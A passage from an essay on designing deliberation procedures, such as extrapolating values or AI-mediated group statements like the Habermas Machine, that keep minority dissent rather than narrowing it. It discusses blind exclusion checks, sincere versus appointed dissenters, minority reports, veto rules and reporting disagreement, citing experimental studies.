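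Suppose the blind judges find 12 of the 40 dissenters and 18 of the 60 supporters confused, which is 30 per cent of each side. Excluding these 30 people would leave 42 supporters among 70 people, so agreement would still be 60 per cent. The organisers' 25.7-point gain would disappear, because it came from applying the rule to only one side.

MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who argued for blind analysis in *Nature*, say it also exposes researchers to unexpected patterns, which make them examine their theories and methods more carefully. Here the organisers would discover confusion among 18 of their supporters, which they had no reason to look for while everyone agreed with them.

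The rule could produce unequal rates without being biased. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied a system on X in which a diverse group of users must agree that a post is misleading. The system flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. Renault and colleagues found no meaningful excess of Republicans on the site, and concluded that political bias did not explain the difference. One side of a moral dispute may likewise make more mistakes than the other. A better test of bias is whether the rates change when the judges no longer know which side a person is on.

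A rule can be unfair even when judges apply it equally to everyone. For example, a rule that counts anyone torn between two values as confused will exclude people who are right to be torn, even if blind judges apply it accurately. The blind check can show whether people follow the independence rule when they apply a test, but they must also justify the test itself.

### Counting where people end up

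In the comments on his chain of seven selves, Armstrong suggested looking at all the final values an extrapolation could reach. If there are few, he argued, the process determines the outcome more than people's initial values do. He imagined ten trillion moral starting points leading to a thousand end states and called such a process clearly flawed.

The commenter gjm asked why, since many procedures for finding a best answer have infinitely many possible starting points and only a few acceptable endpoints. For example, people may make all sorts of first guesses about a restaurant bill, but everyone who adds it up correctly gets the same total. Cousin_it suggested that a small number of end states might even mean there is an objective morality. Armstrong meant his example to rule that out, since a thousand different answers cannot all be the one true morality. But as Larks replied, morality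 might allow several acceptable answers.

Hundreds of starting points typically led to only 22 end states, which Freivogel counts in favour of reflective equilibrium. Armstrong would worry that the rules had determined which end states were reached.

The number of different answers a procedure gives cannot alone show whether it has learned or narrowed. Given the same bill, a calculator that adds correctly and one that always shows 40 each give a single answer, whatever we guessed beforehand. To tell them apart, we have to change the bill. Designers could similarly change a fact that ought to matter, such as by supposing that the animals in Otto's shows feel no pain. If the procedure still reaches the same verdict for the same reasons, it is probably not responding to the animals' pain.

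This check requires some agreement about which facts should matter, and people may disagree about that too. The count also depends on how finely we describe the end states, since a description as broad as "everyone should have a good life" might cover all thousand of Armstrong's.

### When a correction removes a great deal

Suppose Alma believes that the family next door poisoned her dog. Eighteen of her twenty judgments about the family depend on this belief, including that they deserve no help and that their children should not play with hers. A vet then shows that the dog ate a poisonous mushroom, and she drops all eighteen. She has learned something, even though she kept only 10 per cent of her judgments.

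Putting the removed judgments back gives a more accurate picture than the share of judgments kept. Ines kept two of her three judgments, or 67 per cent, when she stopped answering her sister's calls, which is a much larger share than Alma kept. But Ines has no answer if her sister reaches her on the phone, whereas Alma can explain what the vet found if someone argues again that the family deserves no help.

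Narrowing is harder to detect in Nora's case. Suppose she again hears ten critics and becomes 96 per cent sure of her group's doctrine. Nobody has excluded a critic, so the Price equation attributes the whole change to people changing their views, and her record of removals is empty. If a critic comes back to argue again, she becomes more confident, and she reaches the same 96 per cent whatever order the critics speak in. The result changes if the designers start with a Nora who never heard the leader's warning, but they would think to try that only if they already suspected the warning.

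## Rules that keep dissent in the procedure

Tests can detect narrowing only after it has happened, and only if someone thinks to run them. Designers can also write rules beforehand that make dissent harder to lose.

Suppose a charity asks 100 people how much of its money to spend on animals. Eighty believe that pain is equally bad whoever feels it. The other twenty think that duties come from relationships, such as being someone's parent, neighbour or employer, and that pain alone gives nobody a claim on our help. If the charity starts from the majority's principle, the only question left is how much pain a hen or a fish can feel. The group might agree about that quite easily, but only because the twenty had no chance to object.

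Seven rules would make this less likely.

| Rule | What it keeps in | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several groups reflect separately before they meet | Arguments that a single group would overlook | More people and more time |
| People who really disagree speak for themselves | Objections that the majority would state badly | Conflict |
| Organisers exclude people only for faults they can show independently | People whose only fault is disagreeing | Sincere defenders of terrible views stay |
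| Minorities write reports that later stages must answer | Objections that a summary would drop | Time spent on weak objections |
| People can leave without penalty and still get a hearing | The views of those who leave | Old quarrels continue |
| Anyone with a new consideration can reopen a question | Considerations that arrive late | Decisions are less final |
| The group may report that it did not agree | Disagreement that remains | No single answer to act on |

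The evidence for these rules is uneven. Psychologists have tested real dissent in experiments, and AI researchers have tested written critiques. The case for the other rules depends more on examples and on the arithmetic of who gets counted.

### Starting apart

Suppose each of five groups has a 20 per cent chance of thinking of a certain argument. If they work separately, the chance that at least one thinks of it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. If they share ideas from the beginning, they may all follow whoever speaks first, and the chance could be much closer to 20 per cent.

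The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War, applies this idea to individuals. *Improving deliberation* explains that people state their opinions anonymously and independently before any discussion, then see one another's opinions and reasons, often over several rounds. The Zurich experiment gives some support for collecting independent opinions first, because students' estimates became more alike once they saw each other's.

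If the charity divided its 100 people at random into groups of ten, a typical group would contain two dissenters, outnumbered four to one. It might do better to let the twenty dissenters begin in two groups of their own, where they can work out what they think. Like-minded groups often become more extreme, so these groups would need a facilitator and discussion rules like those in Finland. When all the groups meet, they should exchange arguments as well as conclusions, so that they learn why they disagree.

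### Real dissenters and appointed ones

The charity could save trouble by asking a few of the eighty to argue against their own principle. The Catholic Church created a similar role in 1587, the devil's advocate, who argued against each proposed saint. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubts that such role-playing works. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), she describes two experiments that compared it with sincere dissent.

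In the first, people sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and communicated by computer. They had to agree on compensation for an injured person's pain and suffering, and everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had written all the messages participants received, which told each participant that two of the others agreed with her. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used the same arguments.

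Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides evenly, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original position.

In the second experiment, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds. An accomplice typed the same dissenting script each time, either as a sincere dissenter or as a devil's advocate. Some groups knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the script, some knew that she disagreed with it, and some did not know what she thought. Only sincere dissent led people to suggest more solutions and more creative ones. The devil's advocate had no such effect, even when the group knew she agreed with the script. Nemeth suggests that people treat someone playing a role differently because they cannot hope to change her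 mind.

The researchers had invented the sincere dissenters too, so participants' belief that someone disagreed with them made the difference. A simulated critic may therefore have little effect on people who know it is simulated. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups of senior and junior members in which an AI posted counterarguments. Interviews showed that the seniors often discounted its counterarguments.

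Nemeth measured thoughts and solutions, not whether people reached the right decision. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked groups of three students to choose a pilot for an airline. One of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, chosen so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest. A group could discover the best candidate only by pooling its members' information.

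| Members' choices before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, and all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when nobody started with the right answer. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average, compared with 15 for those that agreed, and mentioned more of the information. Members of one group that agreed from the start stopped once they found that their choices matched, without mentioning anything about the candidates.

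These results are good evidence for including people who disagree, but the researchers could not assign students to groups fully at random because they had to group them by their existing preferences. An earlier experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus found no benefit from disagreement. A question about values may also have no best answer, although the relevant arguments can still be spread among different people, as they were in the zoo example.

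Appointed critics can help. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite reviews in which devil's advocates improved groups' decisions, though perhaps only by giving the discussion more structure. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared devil's advocates with real disagreement in a study of 201 employees and managers. Real disagreement did more to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

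The charity should therefore let the twenty speak for themselves, and appoint a critic only if it can't find a real one. The Catholic Church abolished its traditional role of appointed critic in 1983, but it still heard from a real critic when it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood. It invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to argue against her, though it decided that his argument was irrelevant.

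### Objections that need an answer

A group can listen politely to a dissenter and then carry on as before. The philosopher Helen Longino argued that scientific communities need four norms if criticism is to improve what they believe. *Science, Values, and Democracy* (2021) lists them from her book *The Fate of Knowledge*:

- Public venues: the community has recognised places for criticising its evidence, methods and assumptions.
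- Uptake: members respond to criticism and do not merely tolerate it.
- Shared standards: critics can appeal to standards that the people they criticise also accept.
- Tempered equality: everyone qualified has equal intellectual authority, so a person's power does not make her arguments count for more.

Longino also thought communities need diverse perspectives. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* explains that people with different background assumptions can more easily notice and question what others take for granted. The eighty may never have asked why pain creates duties, because none of them doubts that it does.

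The norm of shared standards is harder to apply to values than to science. If the charity counts an argument as relevant only when it is about pain, the twenty cannot say anything relevant. Both sides must already accept the standards, such as getting the facts right and being willing to apply a principle to one's own case.

Written minority reports would put Longino's norm of uptake into practice. Dissenters would state their objections in their own words. At the next stage, the others would have to accept each objection, give a reason for rejecting it, or list it as unanswered.

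Suppose the twenty object that if all pain is equally bad, a mother has no more reason to comfort her own child than to comfort a stranger's dog. They also object that nobody has explained how pain on its own can create a duty.

The eighty have a good reply to the first objection. How bad a pain is and who ought to relieve it are separate questions, so a mother can put her child first without thinking that the dog's pain matters less. The eighty have not answered the second objection in a way the twenty accept, so it goes on the list of unanswered objections.

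The eighty then ask whether anyone has a duty to an abandoned baby with no family. The twenty answer that a baby depends on the people around it, and that dependence is a relationship. Twelve of the twenty notice that farm animals also depend on the people who breed and keep them. These twelve come to support spending money on farm animals, but not wild ones, without giving up their starting point.

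Now 92 of the 100 support helping farm animals, and the 100 still disagree 80 to 20 about wild animals. The new agreement came from following an argument, and no one was removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* contrasts Karl Popper, who thought criticism served to eliminate false theories, with John Stuart Mill, who thought it could also improve them, as it improved the minority's view here.

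Requiring replies to objections takes time, but ignoring them can do harm. In the study with senior and junior members, juniors felt there was less room for their concerns when the group ignored the AI's counterarguments. When the AI rewrote juniors' private objections and posted them, the juniors wrote more but felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied. That is a reason to let dissenters write their own reports.

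### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built an AI system that drafts statements for a group and revises them in response to criticism. Its designers named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who thought that rational people would agree if they deliberated under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

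Small groups, usually of five, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, the procedure had five steps:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion.
2. A language model drafted 16 possible group statements. A second model predicted how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The system repeated this to produce several statements.
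3. The participants ranked those statements themselves, and the same voting rule chose one.
4. Each person privately criticised the chosen statement, and the system used the criticisms to write revised versions.
5. The participants ranked the revised versions, then said whether they preferred the winner to the original statement.

Participants preferred the revised statement about two-thirds of the time. In a further experiment, people also preferred statements that took account of their criticisms to new statements written without those criticisms. The preference for revised statements was therefore not only due to their coming later or to participants having worked on them. In another experiment, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, although the mediators were not professionals.

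The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side of a question, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In one set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement did not rise in other groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions, without a group statement.

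Opinions moved towards the majority on average, but minorities sometimes grew too. Among discussions that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. People who liked the final statement more also moved more towards the rest of their group. They may have found the statement's reasons convincing, or been influenced by seeing what looked like the group's verdict.

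The researchers used a program to place each text on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much weight each side's opinions had in the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average and had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the criticisms, their weight rose to 0.36. If the minority's opinions were at 0 on the line and the majority's at 100, the statement would have moved from 71 to 64.

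This is good evidence that written criticism can give a minority more influence. But the line shows only which side a statement favours, not whether it includes the minority's reasons. A statement could move towards the charity's twenty by recommending less money for animals, yet leave out everything they said about relationships. Outside raters found no significant difference between the machine's statements and the human mediators' in whether they included the minority's view.

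### What later work found

Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that minorities had this influence only on average. The machine's voting rule can still let a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose a language model would write 99 neutral statements for every one that insults a minority, and people see no difference between the neutral ones. If 51 per cent prefer the insulting statement, the rule selects it.

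Chooi and colleagues propose giving every group veto power in proportion to its size. A group of 20 per cent of the participants can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 80 per cent of the possible statements to it. Even 2 per cent of the participants could block the insult, because they prefer 99 per cent of the statements to it. In tests with simulated voters, the machine's voting rule sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group would have vetoed.

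AI summaries of many people's opinions can also underrepresent minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and scored from 0 to 1 how well their summaries captured each person's opinion. On a question about tariffs, scores were up to 0.08 lower for people who thought most Americans disagreed with them than for the rest. On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the gap was only about 0.02. Another model produced the scores, and it agreed only moderately with human judges. Newer systems may also do better. One suggested explanation for the gap is that these people often expressed themselves with less confidence, so the summaries may have underrepresented hesitant views as well as unpopular ones.

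*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) suggests reaching agreement among 1,000 people in stages. A hundred tables of ten each find common ground, then groups of ten tables do the same, and so on. This would let people check the statements at every stage, but it could remove a minority's views very quickly. If each table had eight people on one side and two on the other, and passed on only the majority's view, the next stage would receive a hundred identical statements, and the views of a fifth of the participants would be missing. Sending a minority report along with each statement would prevent this.

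### Who stays in, and for how long

The 2024 study recommends making sure that participants are prepared to contribute in good faith. This is sensible, but some of the eighty might say that anyone who denies that pain matters is not arguing in good faith. The charity should therefore exclude people only for faults that are independent of their views, such as taking money from either a meat company or an animal charity, and can use blind judges to apply the rule evenly. The drawback is that Otto would stay if he is sincere and well informed.

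People who leave also need protection. Suppose the eight who still oppose spending on animals get tired of being outnumbered and leave. Everyone who remains supports helping farm animals, so the charity could announce unanimous agreement, although the true figure is 92 per cent. The charity should still count the eight, keep their report among the objections that need an answer, and invite them to comment on later drafts. Nobody should lose money, housing or friends by leaving, because people who fear those losses may not feel free to object.

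Counting absent or silent people can greatly change the result. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) examined records of people solving a logic puzzle together online, about a fifth of whom never posted a message. It found that 57 per cent of the groups ended in full agreement when only active members counted, but 24 per cent did when everyone counted and silent members kept their last recorded answer. Silence and departure do not always mean dissent, however. Some people are busy, and some who leave want nothing more to do with the group, so the charity should offer them a hearing without requiring them to take part.

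A right to reopen questions would let anyone return to a question by presenting a new consideration or showing that an old one was never answered. This protects considerations that come too late for the original discussion. If someone later pointed out that many garden birds have come to depend on the people who feed them, the twelve who distinguished farm animals from wild ones would have to reconsider that distinction.

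Tessler and colleagues (2026) describe how the United States changed the way it allocates kidneys for transplant. In the early 2000s, people objected to the existing system, partly because it might discriminate against older patients. Many rounds of consultation with patients, experts and others led to a new formula that took account of ten factors. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, but the process took 20 years. AI can speed up summarising opinions, but as *Habermolt* (2026) notes, participants must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. Requiring something new before reopening a question would keep people from reopening questions just to paralyse the group, a tactic the wartime saboteurs' manual recommended.

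### When the group does not agree

If organisers treat agreement as the only successful result, they have a reason to leave out whoever prevents it. Letting a group report that it disagrees removes that reason. The philosophical case for allowing such reports is compatible with Habermas. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus.

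The technology does not require combining people's opinions into one statement either. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that designers could ask the Habermas Machine to describe where people disagree. Pol.is, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements, already maps groups of opinion without combining them.

Permission to disagree matters especially in simulations. When groups of language models replayed the online discussions of the logic puzzle, they agreed more than the human groups had. A procedure that relied on such simulations could report agreement that real people would not have reached.

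The charity could report that 92 of its 100 advisers support helping farm animals, that they split 80 to 20 on wild animals, and that no one has explained to the minority's satisfaction how pain creates duties. This report would give the charity less guidance than a single recommended sum, but more information about what its advisers think.

### Noise, manipulation and hateful views

Keeping dissent in the procedure also means keeping some bad arguments, and people may try to exploit the rules. Someone could submit the same objection fifty times. The charity can treat the copies as one objection and answer it once, because the rules protect considerations and give no extra weight to repetition. Tessler and colleagues noted in 2026 that a system that adds up how strongly people feel may reward those who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, so nobody gains influence by claiming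 to care a hundred times as much.

Hateful views are a harder problem. The Habermas Machine may produce a harmful statement if people submit harmful opinions, as its designers acknowledge. Organisers can forbid threats and insults, since anyone can identify these without taking a side. Otto could then argue for his animal shows but not threaten the people who want to stop them.

Hateful views can hurt the people they target even when they are expressed politely. Those people should not have to defend their equality at every meeting. Others can write the reply, and the organisers can reuse it until someone raises a new point. Existing rights should also stay in force during the discussion, so that listening to someone who wants to take them away does not put them at risk.

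The right to a hearing should also not automatically include a veto. Chooi and colleagues' rule protects minorities from majorities, whether or not those minorities deserve to win. For example, a hostile 20 per cent could block a statement in favour of equal rights if they preferred more than 80 per cent of the alternatives.

### Deciding without agreement

A group that must keep answering dissenters can still make decisions, because people don't have to agree on a decision to make it. The charity could take a vote, set a budget for two years, and publish the minority's report with the result, but it could not describe an 80 to 20 vote as a consensus.

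A group can still reach a decision when its members have vetoes. Chooi and colleagues prove that a slightly weakened version of their rule always leaves some options to choose from, though possibly none that anyone likes. For example, if each of 100 people strikes out 0.95 per cent of the possible statements, at least 5 per cent are left.

The objection is stronger when a choice is irreversible. If the charity could spend its money only once, it would have more reason to wait, because it could not correct a mistake afterward. But if the eighty are right, animals will suffer during the discussion, and those who prefer things as they are will get their way in the meantime. A deadline is reasonable as long as the charity does not treat objections it ran out of time to answer as answered.

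### The designers have already chosen

Anyone who adopts these seven rules has already made choices that affect the result. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's goals, training data and method of combining opinions all reflect a view of what deliberation is for. Chooi and colleagues' veto has the same problem, because how much a minority can block depends on which statements the language model tends to write. They say people would have to find this range of statements broadly acceptable.

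The seven rules also favour people who think values should be open to revision through argument. Suppose one of the charity's advisers believes a sacred text has settled how people should treat animals. She can write a minority report, but a rule that lets anyone reopen the question already conflicts with her view. Yudkowsky had a similar worry when he refused to give CEV a bill of rights.

This objection is correct, but it applies to every procedure. If the charity had no rules about dissent, it would still have to decide whom to invite, who speaks first and when to stop, and the eighty would probably make most of those decisions. Writing the rules down at least lets people see and dispute them.

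The charity can also reduce its own influence by letting the twenty choose one of the facilitators, repeating the process with different rules, and reporting any conclusions that change. It can let people challenge the rules through the same procedure. For example, the adviser with the sacred text could ask the group to reconsider the right to reopen questions, and the group would have to give her a reason if it kept that right.
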